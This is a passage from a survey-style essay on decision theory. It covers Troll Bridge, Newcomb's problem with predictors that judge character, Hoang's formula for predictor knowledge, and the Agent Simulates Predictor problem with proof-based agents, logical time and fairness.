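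Demski thought the dispute was almost entirely about whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it controls the consistency of PA. One commenter argued that the agent has the direction of control backwards, because whether its reasoning is consistent determines whether it crosses. On this view, an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide what to do, and Demski agreed.

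This answer is attractive but awkward for anyone who wants to one-box because of a proof. The agent in Newcomb's problem also reasons from its act to a mathematical fact that the act doesn't cause, namely that PA proves it one-boxes. A rule that blocked every inference of this kind would make the agent two-box. One difference is that either choice in Newcomb's problem is compatible with sound arithmetic, whereas the agent at the bridge can cross only if arithmetic is unsound. Nobody in the discussion turned this difference into a general rule for telling good inferences from bad ones.

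Demski describes the result as a catch-22. The chicken rule protects agents from spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but leaves them open to Troll Bridge. He considers giving up the rule, which would require some other way to exclude spurious proofs, or accepting that Troll Bridge is too hard. In the comments he favours a third approach, in which the agent learns from experience what follows from its acts and doesn't have to deduce it. After crossing many similar bridges safely, it could expect to cross the next one safely too. The drawback is that its expectations about an act may conflict with what its own axioms imply, and Demski thinks any agent that gets across the bridge will have to accept this.

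## A predictor that knows only the agent's character

A proof-based agent can establish that a forecast depends on its choice because it can read its own source code and the predictor's. Nobody has a person's source code, so anyone predicting a person's choice in Newcomb's problem has to rely on outward signs, such as the person's face, a record of their earlier choices or the habits of similar people.

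*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes several such predictors. One knows whether the agent is Scottish or English, and knows that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. Another has seen how the agent chose in the past. A third has painted the clear box green, the agent's favourite colour, so the agent will struggle to leave it behind. None of them runs the agent's decision procedure or anything like it. But by the evidential calculation, one-boxing is worth more even if the predictor is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

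The agent can't prove anything about forecasts like these. It has to ask which part of it, if any, they depend on.

### From an exact copy to a rough likeness

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts with the strongest possible dependence and then weakens it. A deterministic AI system wants money only for itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, puts the two far apart and gives them identical inputs. Each can either send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for itself.

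A causal decision theorist takes the $1,000, because nothing the system does can affect what its copy sends. Carlsmith thinks this is crazy. Unless a computer malfunctions, the two systems will do the same thing, so either both get a million or both get a thousand. A causal decision theorist who is 99% sure that the copy will keep the $1,000 values sending the million at $10,000, even though a system that sends the million will get a million back.

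Each system also has a whiteboard. If one of them wants certain words to appear on the other's board, it only has to write them on its own board. If someone offers it ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, it will fail.

Carlsmith makes a similar argument about Newcomb's problem by imagining practice rounds with play money. The player tries every pattern of one-boxing and two-boxing, sometimes lunging for the second box at the last moment or letting the number of letters in his next sentence decide. Omega is right every time. When he then plays for real money, he will feel that he can decide what the opaque box contains.

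A predictor who knew only the player's character would fail in these practice rounds, since nobody can tell from a face how many letters a sentence will have. Carlsmith accepts that this weakens the intuition. He says the sense of control is strongest when the agent can do anything for any reason and the correlation remains. He is tempted to two-box himself when the predictor is a long-dead great-grandfather who was right 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic, even though the evidential calculation gives an expected $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing.

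He still thinks one should one-box if the correlation holds in the real case. If the copying process introduced small errors, or one system had a red hat and the other a blue one, the two systems' whiteboards might differ, but both systems would probably press the same button. Likewise, a predictor might be accurate only when real money is at stake, and that would be enough to justify one-boxing.

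Some differences between an agent and its copy matter more than wearing different hats. Suppose one system sees a light that means its copy has already chosen. It might reason that the copy's choice is settled, so it may as well take the $1,000. The copy saw no light, so it may not have reasoned this way. The agent has to ask whether sending the million after seeing the light still makes it more likely that the copy sent the million without seeing it. A predictor that knows only the agent's character raises the same difficulty, because the agent may have thoughts at the boxes that the predictor never considered.

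Some causal decision theorists hope to justify one-boxing by arguing that if Omega makes its forecast by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. If it is, one-boxing would cause Omega to fill the box. Carlsmith objects that a simulated agent who cared only about itself would have no reason to help the real one. The argument also doesn't apply to a predictor who reads faces, because she doesn't simulate the agent.

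### The part of the agent that a predictor can foresee

Soares agrees with Carlsmith about what to do but disagrees about what controls the forecast. He illustrates this with Omicron, Omega's little sister, who can easily work out whether a person will one-box but not what they will draw on a whiteboard.

In Soares's view, Omicron can do this because people use only a small part of themselves to solve a simple problem. Someone who reduces Newcomb's problem to its payoffs and compares them isn't drawing on their memories or mood. If Omicron reasons accurately about that small procedure, the procedure's output controls her forecast, but the rest of the person doesn't because Omicron never examined it.

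Soares compares this to two calculations that share a step. One person uses a calculator to check whether 7 divides 1331, and bets accordingly. Later, someone else checks whether 1331 is prime, which involves the same division. It would be odd to say the primality check determined the bet, when only the shared division did.

Carlsmith replied that if a squid-like creature ten light-years away shared his decision procedure, he would still feel that he was controlling something very far away. Soares asked him to imagine the two of them playing a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go for the stag, but one who tries alone gets nothing. Both would recognise the game, do the same short calculation and make the same choice. The calculation would control both of them, and neither would control the other. If they instead had to draw a picture that would make a child laugh, with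 a bonus for drawing the same thing, they would draw different things, because each drawing would depend on personal details that the other person lacked.

A forecast made from someone's character can depend on their choice, but only to the extent that the choice comes from something the predictor has understood. One commenter pointed out an awkward consequence for a person who is still deciding between causal decision theory and Soares's theory. If Omicron knows what each theory recommends but can't tell which one the person will adopt, her forecast doesn't depend on that decision, so the person gains nothing in this game by adopting the theory that one-boxes. Soares says that people who waver over Newcomb's problem have messier and more individual decision procedures than he does. Omicron would also find them harder to predict, and they would have less control over her forecast.

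Another commenter suggested that agents could choose at a level of detail that suits the predictor. The agent and the predictor would treat whatever is common knowledge between them as a shared decision procedure and let it influence what each of them does. An agent facing a predictor who knows little about it would then follow a rule simple enough for her to foresee. This would give the agent control it might otherwise lack, but only if the agent knows what the predictor knows.

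Soares also answers the objection that real predictors make mistakes. He splits any such problem into the case where the prediction is accurate and the case where it is not. He says the rival theorists all agree on how to combine the cases, so anyone who disagrees with him must disagree about a perfectly accurate predictor. He has sketched a proof of this but has not verified it.

This argument seems unreliable when the predictor knows little. For example, if the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everybody, the agent should take both boxes. Her forecast is accurate if the agent one-boxes and inaccurate if it two-boxes, so the agent can't give these two cases fixed weights, because its choice determines which one it is in.

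### Traits that accompany the choice

MacAskill argues that functional decision theorists will have to two-box against most predictors. If the predictor knows only that the agent is Scottish, for example, the forecast and the choice are linked only by a statistical regularity, which functional decision theorists ignore. Demski suggested that they could accept this conclusion. MacAskill replied that the theory would then lose much of its appeal, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor made its forecast.

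How much the theory covers depends on what counts as dependence. Levinstein and Soares describe it in terms of processes that implement one mathematical function, like the two calculators, and a predictor who reads faces implements no such function. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, use a broader notion. They write the expected utility of an act A as

EU(A) = Σ P(K) Σ P(C | K, A) × U(K, C, A),

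where the first sum runs over upstream facts K, which the agent holds fixed, and the second over downstream facts C, which it allows to vary. For a causal decision theorist, the downstream facts are those that the act causally influences. For a functional decision theorist, they are those that the decision procedure influences. (An evidential decision theorist replaces P(K) with P(K | A), so that the act is also evidence about upstream facts.) Isaacs and Levinstein add that the predictor need not run the procedure, as long as its output somehow influences her forecast.

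MacAskill's predictors look less alike on this account. Being Scottish may have shaped someone's decision procedure but didn't result from it, so nationality is upstream of the procedure, as the lesion is in the smoking lesion problem. A record of earlier choices is downstream of the procedure that made them, although it made them in other situations. A face could be either, since the shape of someone's jaw is upstream but a look of determination may come from having resolved to one-box.

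MacAskill doubts that anyone can draw the line sharply. Suppose a physical condition, like the lesion, both disposes people to one-box and causes money to appear in the opaque box. A functional decision theorist two-boxes. Now suppose the money appears because someone inspects the condition, sees that it will make the person one-box, and fills the box. MacAskill expects functional decision theorists to one-box here, and asks why it should matter so much that the causal path runs through another agent. The case can also be varied gradually, with inspectors who understand less and less of what they are doing, or a condition that becomes more and more like a mind making predictions. At some point in each series, a tiny change would switch the theory's recommendation.

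Functional decision theorists can answer part of this. If the inspector responds only to the condition, she is responding to something upstream of the choice, so functional decision theorists can two-box however clever she is. If she also works out what the person will conclude, they can one-box. An agent's best act can also switch suddenly even if the dependence grows smoothly. Evidential decision theorists, for example, switch from two-boxing to one-boxing when the predictor's accuracy passes 50.05%. But they can say what they are measuring, whereas nobody has given functional decision theorists a scale for partial dependence.

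Evidential decision theorists treat every correlation as relevant, so they need another way to deal with the lesion. Many rely on the tickle defence. Suppose the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. A woman who notices this desire (the "tickle") already has evidence that she has the lesion. Among people with the same desire, smokers are no more likely than abstainers to have it, so smoking tells her nothing more and she may as well enjoy it. Carlsmith borrows a similar example from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. People who run to work tend to be late already, but someone who wakes up with broken clocks shouldn't walk just to avoid evidence that he is late, because many of those runners know they are late and he knows that he doesn't have that information.

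By the same reasoning, an agent that knows its own character may have no reason to one-box when the predictor reads only character. Suppose half of all people are inclined to one-box and half to two-box, and nine in ten follow their inclination. The predictor reads the inclination perfectly from people's faces and bases her forecast only on that. She will have forecast one-boxing for 90% of the people who one-box and 10% of those who two-box. The evidential calculation therefore favors one-boxing for an agent that doesn't know its own inclination. But an agent that knows its inclination also knows whether the opaque box is full, because the predictor fills it only for people inclined to one-box. Either way, the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

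The defence works only if the agent can observe everything that connects the trait with the act, which Ahmed describes as assuming that the inputs to one's decision are transparent. But the lesion could make people value smoking more without their knowing what they value, even as they act on it, and then an evidential decision theorist would still abstain from smoking. The correlation also survives if the predictor has foreseen what the agent will do after noticing its inclination. For example, if Omicron expected the agent to reason from "I am inclined to one-box" to taking both boxes, she left the opaque box empty.

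In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) says that Yudkowsky and Soares are too quick to dismiss evidential decision theory over cases like the lesion. He finds Ahmed and Huw Price convincing when they argue that such medical cases would have to be highly unusual.

Carlsmith's practice rounds give another reason to be suspicious of such cases. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and a player lives through the problem a million times and never smokes. If the correlation held, he would be born without the lesion nearly every time, despite the 50% rate. He would then seem to control whether he has it, and abstaining would no longer look silly. More plausibly, the correlation would disappear once he was free to experiment. Carlsmith expects the same is true of some versions of Newcomb's problem.

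### How much more the predictor knows

After an agent has examined its own inclinations, any remaining correlation between the prediction and the agent's choice must come from something the predictor knows and the agent doesn't. In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, Hoang (2020) derives a formula for how much more the predictor has to know.

Hoang divides an agent, Alice, into a part that forms beliefs and a part that decides, and the first is never certain what the second will do. The predictor has all of Alice's data and more, and started with the same prior beliefs. She works out a probability ω that Alice will one-box, and then fills the opaque box with probability ω. Let p be Alice's own probability that she will one-box, and σ² the variance of ω from Alice's point of view, which measures how far she expects the predictor's estimate to differ from her own. Hoang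 then shows that:

- Alice's expected value for ω is p, because the predictor started with the same beliefs and has only added data.
- If Alice one-boxes, this is evidence that ω was high, and the probability that the box is full rises to p + σ²/p.
- If she two-boxes, the probability falls to p − σ²/(1 − p).

The difference between these last two probabilities is σ²/(p(1 − p)). One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when this difference is at least the ratio of the clear box's prize to the opaque box's prize, which is 0.001 with the usual payoffs.

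Suppose Alice thinks she is equally likely to one-box or two-box, and that seeing her face would move the predictor's estimate from 50% to either 49% or 51%. The difference is then 0.0004, and she should two-box. If seeing her face would move the estimate to 45% or 55% instead, the difference is 0.01 and she should one-box. One-boxing becomes the better choice once the estimate moves by more than about 1.6 percentage points. If the predictor knows nothing that Alice doesn't, σ² is zero and she should two-box whatever the prizes. If the predictor is nearly always certain, the difference is close to 1, and she should one-box as long as the opaque box has the larger prize.

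Hoang thinks others might realistically know us better than we know ourselves. For example, a philosopher who has posed Newcomb's problem to generations of students may have become very good at guessing their answers. But Hoang's proof requires the predictor to have all of Alice's data. He leaves open the more common case, where Alice and the predictor each know things the other doesn't.

His formula also measures only correlation. It would give the same result if the predictor's extra data were a scan showing Alice had a lesion that makes people two-box. A functional decision theorist could accept the mathematics and still take both boxes in that case.

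Wolpert and Benford argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. They call the predictor's accuracy a red herring because nobody can play both games at once, whether the predictor is right 60% of the time or always. This is compatible with Hoang's result, since accuracy still affects the payoffs within the one-boxer's game. Wolpert and Benford also claim that their analysis would be the same if the predictor made her "prediction" after the choice, which suggests that the analysis does not depend on causation.

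Neither of their games quite describes a predictor who goes by character. In the one-boxer's game, she sets how the forecast g responds to the choice y. Here she can only set how it responds to a character trait t, so that

P(g | y) = Σ P(g | t) P(t | y),

where the sum runs over the possible traits. If the agent can choose in the same way whatever its trait, then y carries no information about t, and therefore none about g. The agent is then playing the two-boxer's game. Wolpert and Benford remark that an agent with this freedom can change how accurate the predictor is. That would be an astonishing power to have over Omega, but it is an ordinary one to have over somebody who goes by nationality. Any Scot who decides to two-box makes her record a little worse.

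### When do two processes compute the same function?

Functional decision theorists could try to avoid these borderline cases by one-boxing only when the predictor computes the same function as the agent, but MacAskill argues that there is no fact of the matter about whether it does. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the sign has its usual meaning abroad, the foreign calculator computes the sum and then reverses its sign. If a minus sign means "positive" there, the two machines do the same calculation and differ only in notation. Nothing about the machines themselves determines which description is correct. The same would apply to an agent and a predictor who simulates it, so whether the agent should one-box would depend on an arbitrary choice of interpretation.

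MacAskill adds that, on most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because people can match its states to the steps of a calculation in different ways. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's procedure. If it did, the agent would have to imagine a different economy whenever it imagined choosing differently.

One reply is that dependence doesn't require two processes to be the same. If 2 + 2 were 5, the ordinary calculator would show 5 and the foreign one −5, so the second result depends on the first under either description. In a 2026 online discussion, a defender of functional decision theory turned this into a practical test in which the agent assumes that its own procedure outputs one-boxing and checks whether it can infer anything new about the forecast.

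The defender's example was a pair of twins whose programs are written in two languages that are identical except that capital and small letters are swapped. One twin is in a red room and the other in a blue room, so their inputs differ as well as their code. But one twin can prove that its reasoning would still be valid if "red" and "blue" were exchanged, and that translating a program between the languages never changes what it does. So if it cooperates, the other twin does too. This is close to Nesov's account of dependence.

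The test also applies to the economy. If the agent could find the match only by first working out its own output, it would learn nothing new about the economy by assuming that output.

This works well for programs, but it helps less when the predictor relies on faces and records. The agent then has no translation to prove and can only infer from "I one-box" that "she forecast that I would" is probably true. People can make the same kind of inference from smoking to the lesion. A critic in the 2026 discussion went further, arguing that there is no fact about what the predictor's algorithm would have returned if the agent's had returned something else, unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

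Another participant answered that causal decision theorists have a similar problem. The usual definitions of causation are somewhat circular, and philosophers who explain causation by the closest possible world where the agent acts differently have to say which world is closest. This is a fair point, but people can test many causal claims by experiment, and nobody has proposed a comparable experiment for what a mathematical function would have returned.

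### Supposing that the procedure had chosen differently

Schwarz's main complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose something mathematically false, from which anything follows. A functional decision theorist's procedure recommends one-boxing, so by ordinary mathematical reasoning, if it had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been both empty and full.

He adds that the agent's probabilities would stop making sense, because it would still be certain of the axioms of arithmetic while also being certain of a supposition they refute. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek lists the lack of an account of such suppositions as a separate challenge from the theory's counterintuitive recommendations.

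Another of Schwarz's worries applies directly to a predictor who relies on the agent's record. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether an agent who supposes that its procedure gives a different output in this problem may hold fixed the procedure's outputs in other problems. If it may, its earlier choices and the forecast stay the same, so it should two-box. If not, its record changes along with its present choice, so it should one-box. But then, as Schwarz notes, it might sometimes choose an act because of the advantages of choosing a different act in some other problem.

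Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem". Agents of each kind are possible, so the agent doesn't have to suppose any false mathematics. It also suits a predictor who judges character, since she is trying to detect what kind of agent she faces. But if functional decision theorists adopted it, they could no longer assume that a distant twin would have been different if the agent had been. Their theory would also be closer to older proposals by Justin Fisher and David Gauthier, which Schwarz says Yudkowsky and Soares should have discussed.

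Schwarz offers this as a repair to a theory he rejects anyway. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting who will pay. A functional decision theorist refuses, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds refusing insane, since the victim is already being blackmailed and cannot choose not to be.

A commenter objected in 2022 that functional decision theorists do pay if the blackmailer is unreliable enough. If ruin costs $100,000 and he threatens everyone who would pay, then refusing is the more expensive policy once he also threatens more than one in 100,000 of those who wouldn't. Schwarz answered that he can imagine a more reliable blackmailer. Changing the numbers therefore doesn't settle the dispute. Those who pay do better among people who have received the threat, but those who would refuse do better among everyone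 the blackmailer might have threatened. Schwarz thinks the first comparison is more relevant, but admits that he can't prove it. He would rather build a causal decision theorist who is proud enough to refuse blackmail and cares about others, although this agent would still take both boxes.

Schwarz found a different example harder to dismiss. A commenter described a plane with three identical autopilots, and Schwarz replaced them with three human pilots who vote on whether to fly on or land early. The pilots aren't copies of each other, but they all know that they reason from the same data. Flying on is best unless radiation has impaired one of them. A pilot's vote changes the result only if the other two disagree, which would suggest that someone is impaired, so causal reasoning seems to favour voting to land. If all three reason this way, the plane always lands early. An evidential decision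 theorist votes to fly on, because the others will probably do the same, and Schwarz agreed that this is intuitively right. He called the case perplexing at first glance and noted that it would be relatively easy to set up. The pilots know little about each other beyond their shared data and similar judgement. A functional decision theorist can also vote to fly on, but only if three people who think alike count as running one procedure.

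## An agent that can work out the forecast before choosing

In a problem known as Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has so much more computing power than its predictor that it can work out the forecast before it chooses. This extra power costs the agent nearly a million dollars, even though the agent no longer has to guess what is in the opaque box.

### How more computing power makes the agent poorer

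The computer scientist Gary Drescher devised the problem, and Slepnev posted it for discussion in May 2011. It is a version of Newcomb's problem in which Omega predicts the agent's choice from a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much computing power the agent has, without running the agent's program. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and can run Omega's program from start to finish.

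The agent runs Omega's program and sees the forecast. Because the forecast follows from Omega's code, the agent is certain of it whichever act it imagines taking, so it doesn't think the forecast depends on its own reasoning. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whether the opaque box is full or empty, so the agent takes both boxes.

Omega can foresee this without running the agent, because it knows that the agent will compute the forecast and then treat it as settled. Omega therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A program that one-boxed without thinking would have got $1,000,000, because Omega could easily predict its choice.

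The failure fits Nesov's account, in which knowing more can remove a dependence. Once the agent has computed the forecast, it learns nothing new about the forecast by assuming that it will one-box.

Some readers of Slepnev's post suspected a contradiction. One objected that the story explains Omega's behavior by assuming the forecast is correct, but explains the agent's behavior by assuming the forecast would stay the same whatever the agent did. Slepnev answered that Omega does predict correctly. The two assumptions don't conflict, because the second is only a step in the agent's reasoning. The agent always two-boxes, so it never makes the forecast wrong.

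A person who ran Omega's program might well become more willing to one-box after seeing how accurately Omega understood them. Another reader thought the agent should too, but a proof-based agent that follows the chicken rule can't reason this way. If it could prove both the forecast and its accuracy, it would have proved what it was going to do, and the chicken rule would make it do the opposite.

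### Swapping the two theories

In the formal model where a proof-based agent gets the million, the agent has the stronger axioms and Omega has the longer search. The agent loses if they swap these advantages. Omega now searches ZFC proofs up to some length N. It fills the opaque box if it first finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, and otherwise leaves it empty. The agent searches PA proofs of any length, making the same four passes as before, from $1,001,000 down to $0, and acts on the first proof it finds.

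Omega's search has a limit, so Omega always stops, and one could write out its whole run as a PA proof of what it forecast. The agent's search has no limit, so it covers this proof. The agent can then combine the forecast with the rules of the game:

| | Omega filled the box | Omega left the box empty |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent can prove one-boxing pays | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| What the agent can prove two-boxing pays | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

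If Omega filled the box, the agent finds a proof on its first pass that two-boxing pays $1,001,000, and it two-boxes. It can't first find a proof that one-boxing pays $1,001,000. One-boxing with a full box pays only $1,000,000, so such a proof would imply that the agent doesn't one-box. But the agent would one-box because of the proof, so PA would have proved something false.

If Omega left the box empty, neither act can pay $1,001,000 or $1,000,000. Because PA is sound, it could prove that an act pays one of those amounts only if the agent doesn't take that act. But the agent would take the act if it found such a proof, so no such proof exists, and the agent finds nothing on its first two passes. On the third, it finds a proof that two-boxing pays $1,000, and two-boxes.

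So the agent two-boxes whatever Omega forecasts. Omega can prove this in ZFC. The argument needs only that PA is sound, which ZFC proves, and that a record of Omega's run exists, which Omega can prove without knowing what the record contains. The proof is therefore short enough for Omega to find if N is reasonably large. Omega concludes that the agent will two-box, so it leaves the box empty.

The agent has now proved "if I one-box, the payoff is $0" and "if I two-box, the payoff is $1,000", but it can't prove "if I one-box, the payoff is $1,000,000". A commenter on the model said that two-boxing is arguably right for this agent, because it doesn't know that Omega's axioms are consistent and so can't rule out that Omega's forecasts are worthless. The commenter still found it worrying that the agent proves the $0 claim but not the $1,000,000 one. If it had proved both or neither, its proofs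 would at least not have misled it.

Giving the agent stronger axioms doesn't help if it keeps its longer search. Suppose Omega and the agent both reason in ZFC, and ZFC is consistent. If Omega found a proof that the agent one-boxes or a proof that it two-boxes, the agent could find the same proof, and the chicken rule built into its search would make it do the opposite. ZFC would then be inconsistent, so Omega finds no proof and leaves the box empty by default. The agent works this out and two-boxes for $1,000. Omega's forecast is right, but only because its default happened to match the agent's choice.

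The trouble can arise even without mixing limited and unlimited searches. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* presents a version with no limits on length, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. It uses oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions no program can answer in general. A halting oracle can tell whether any given program will ever stop. A second-level oracle can do the same for programs that can consult a halting oracle.

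Idealised machines with oracles make the mathematics cleaner, but the agent still fails. Omega gets a halting oracle, which lets it find out whether ZFC proves a statement. The agent gets a second-level oracle and a larger version of PA, whose axioms include all true statements of the form "for every whole number n, such-and-such holds", where a finite calculation can check each case. The agent's theory can then settle what Omega forecast, because a true statement of this form is already an axiom and a false one has a counterexample that the theory can verify. ZFC proves that the enlarged theory is sound, so the earlier argument still applies. The agent two-boxes, and Omega leaves the box empty. If they swap theories and oracles, the agent one-boxes and gets the million.

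### Which computation comes first?

Demski explains the failure using what he calls logical time, an informal ordering of computations in which one comes later than another if it takes the other's result into account. For example, a chess player considers moving her bishop, imagines how the game would continue, sees that she would lose and moves a different piece. The imagined game comes earlier in logical time than the real one, because the real game depends on how the imagined one turned out.

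Mathematical facts don't happen at any particular time, so the phrase sounds paradoxical. Demski answers that anyone who proves theorems has to prove them in some order. One could list all theorems by the length of their shortest proofs and treat a theorem's place in the list as its time. An agent considering a different choice would then hold fixed the facts that came before its decision and let later ones vary.

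In Agent Simulates Predictor, this misleads the agent. Its weaker axioms give a fairly short proof of what Omega forecast, so the agent treats the forecast as coming before its decision and beyond its influence. But Omega's stronger axioms gave it a shorter way to prove what the agent would do, so the forecast already takes the decision into account. Each computation therefore comes after the other. The agent can't recognise this loop from inside its own theory, but an observer who trusts the stronger axioms can. The observer can also see that agents do better if they act as if they controlled the forecast.

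Such a loop is possible because "later" has two senses. A reasoner can be later by computing for longer, or by using stronger axioms, which may give it a short proof of something that would otherwise take a very long calculation. The agent computes for longer than Omega, but Omega uses stronger axioms. If both use ZFC, Omega isn't later than the agent in either sense, which fits with its failure to find a proof.

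Demski thinks that an agent that uses probabilities can turn the two senses into one. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes. It eventually learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove, so extra computing time has much the same effect as extra axioms. Even an inductor that has run only briefly can forecast what a far more powerful agent will do, as long as the agent behaves in a regular way.

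But a predictor that doesn't run the agent's whole computation always has some chance of being wrong. Demski sees a similar risk in the proof-based model, where it is easy to overlook. Omega can take its shortcut only if the axioms it adds are consistent with the ones it already has, and a predictor that adds axioms might add a false one.

Logical time is more a way of talking than a theory, adding nothing formal to an account of which facts depend on which, and Demski advises against taking it too seriously. People may also disagree about which computations come first. A commenter who took part in the early discussions gave the example of a man stranded in the desert who will get a lift only if the driver can tell from his face that he will pay at the end. The man falsely promises to pay, and the driver sees that he is lying and refuses. The man then says he has reconsidered and will pay.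 He has to convince the driver that he is logically later than the version of himself that lied, and that further thinking on the journey won't change his mind again. This would be fairly easy if they both ordered computations the same way, but the commenter saw no guarantee that agents would have a reason to do so.

In the formal model, the agent and Omega disagree because the agent orders facts by how easy they are to prove in Peano arithmetic (PA), while Omega has access to short proofs that don't exist in PA.

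### Is the problem fair?

No agent can do well on every imaginable problem. For example, someone could offer a prize only to agents that choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore distinguish fair problems from unfair ones. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses and what Omega forecasts it will choose, not on how the agent reaches its choice.

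In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, Chris Leong doubts that the same defence works here, because Omega can forecast the agent reliably only if the agent's algorithm is simple enough. Two agents could therefore make the same choice by different methods and get different forecasts.

Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory (UDT), replied that he considers a problem fair if it captures something about the real world. He believed Drescher had distilled the problem from a bargaining game, and in the discussion of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* he quoted Soares and Fallenstein's description of that game. A human and a UDT agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't know exactly how the agent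 works, but has heard that it is a very good predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and write 1, which it does.

The human wins by being hard to influence. The agent works out that the human wrote 9 and chooses the best response to that. Some readers objected that the human also predicts the agent perfectly, so the agent isn't the better predictor. One reply was that the human knows only one general fact about the agent, while the agent can work out everything the human will do. The human's knowledge would be useless against an opponent that predicted badly.

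In a simpler game, the weaker player can either play safe and get 1 or demand a large share. If it makes the demand, it gets 2 when the stronger player foresees this and gives way, and nothing otherwise. If the stronger player foresees a demand with probability p, the demand is worth 2p on average, so the weaker player should make it whenever p is above 1/2. The stronger player's skill at prediction therefore starts to hurt it once it would foresee a demand more than half the time.

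Soares and Fallenstein found it unsatisfactory that better prediction could harm an agent. Leong was less troubled, because other players sometimes have a reason to act against someone who is too clever. He thought this may be unfair, but it doesn't mean that the person reasons badly. He also suspected that a theory that did well in such problems would do badly in others.

Dai answered that if one theory does well in problems like this one and another does well in the rest, a third could do well in all of them by first working out what kind of problem it faces and then following the appropriate theory. Leong replied that he had meanwhile drafted a similar proposal. But this approach works only if the third theory recognises the problem before computing the forecast and treating it as settled, and if Omega can foresee that it will. A long investigation into which theory to follow could make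 the agent unpredictable.

Slepnev agreed with Leong that Agent Simulates Predictor doesn't seem fair in spirit, and it doesn't translate into any of the three classes of fair problems he had defined for UDT. Those classes, which he considered basically equivalent, are one-player games, programs that can consult a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic (the logic of what a theory can prove about its own proofs). But none of them covers ordinary programs with limited computing time, and Slepnev left open whether someone could find a class that does.

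Another participant argued that the problem looks fair if it is one of a long sequence. Suppose a logical inductor makes the forecasts, and in each round both it and the agent have enough computing power to know what happened in all earlier rounds. If the agent follows a regular policy, the inductor will eventually learn it, whatever the agent's source code looks like. The forecast then depends on what the agent does in each situation, not on how complicated its reasoning is.

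This argument persuades me only in part, because it changes what the predictor knows. In Drescher's version, Omega works from a general description of the agent and has no record of earlier rounds. The argument does show that a predictor with little computing power can respond to an agent's policy, and Leong's worry doesn't apply to such a predictor.

### An accurate predictor and a constant one

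Vanessa Kosoy, who approaches decision theory through learning theory, doubted that the purely logical version was fair. In an exchange with Demski, she recalled joking about a "predictor" with a single line of code that always returns "defect", and a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows the other player will defect. In Newcomb's problem, this predictor would always leave the opaque box empty, supposedly because it had foreseen two-boxing.

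Kosoy was half serious. If a predictor can be arbitrarily weak, it could be this program, which will never fill the box, and nobody thinks an agent should one-box in that case. Demski agreed that some predictors must be so weak that the agent should ignore them. He was willing to stop requiring agents to succeed in the purely logical problem, as long as they succeeded in versions where the predictor learns.

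The constant predictor is right about every agent that two-boxes, so an agent that always two-boxes can't distinguish the constant predictor from an accurate one by checking past forecasts of its own choices. The two predictors differ in their forecasts for agents that one-box, which the constant predictor always gets wrong and an accurate one nearly always gets right.

An agent with plenty of computing power could look for this difference by running the predictor on other programs. It might start with a program that only one-boxes. The constant predictor will leave the box empty for this program too. If a predictor fills the box, it isn't constant, but the agent still doesn't know how it treats more complicated programs. A better test would be a program that computes the forecast, as the agent does, and then one-boxes regardless of the forecast.

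The Omega that searches ZFC proofs passes this test. It can easily prove that such a program one-boxes, because ZFC proves that the forecast calculation will stop and the program ignores the result. So Omega would fill the box for a program with as much computing power as the agent, as long as the program didn't use that power to justify two-boxing. A predictor that gave up on every long-running program would fail the test, and the agent might as well treat its forecast as constant.

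The test shows what Omega forecasts for other programs, which leaves a philosophical question open. A defender of two-boxing can say that the agent isn't one of those programs and that its own box is already empty. A defender of logical control can answer that an agent still deciding doesn't yet know which program it most resembles. The PA agent can't take the second view, because it has already proved that one-boxing pays $0.

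Kosoy also questioned whether a predictor much weaker than the agent could be reliable on its first attempt, since the agent could diagonalise against it by computing the forecast and doing the opposite. Demski replied that the agent could do this but has no particular reason to, so the predictor has no reason to expect it.

An agent that knows the forecast could follow any of four rules:

- If it always one-boxes, an accurate Omega fills the box and the agent gets $1,000,000.
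- If it always two-boxes, an accurate Omega leaves the box empty and the agent gets $1,000.
- If it does whatever Omega forecast, either forecast will be right, and the agent gets $1,000,000 or $1,000.
- If it does the opposite, no forecast can be right, and the agent gets $1,001,000 or nothing.

The commenter who drew up this model under Slepnev's post pointed out that the story leaves out what Omega forecasts under the last two rules. If Omega leaves the box empty in both cases, as the commenter guessed, an agent that does the opposite of the forecast gets nothing. This supports Demski's reply. In that case, always one-boxing is the best of the four rules, but an agent that follows it has to leave $1,000 behind when it already knows what is in the other box.

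Kosoy still wanted to know how the agent finds out that a weak predictor will be right the first time. She thought the agent would have to learn this, perhaps by facing many such predictors one after another.

### Repairs within proof search

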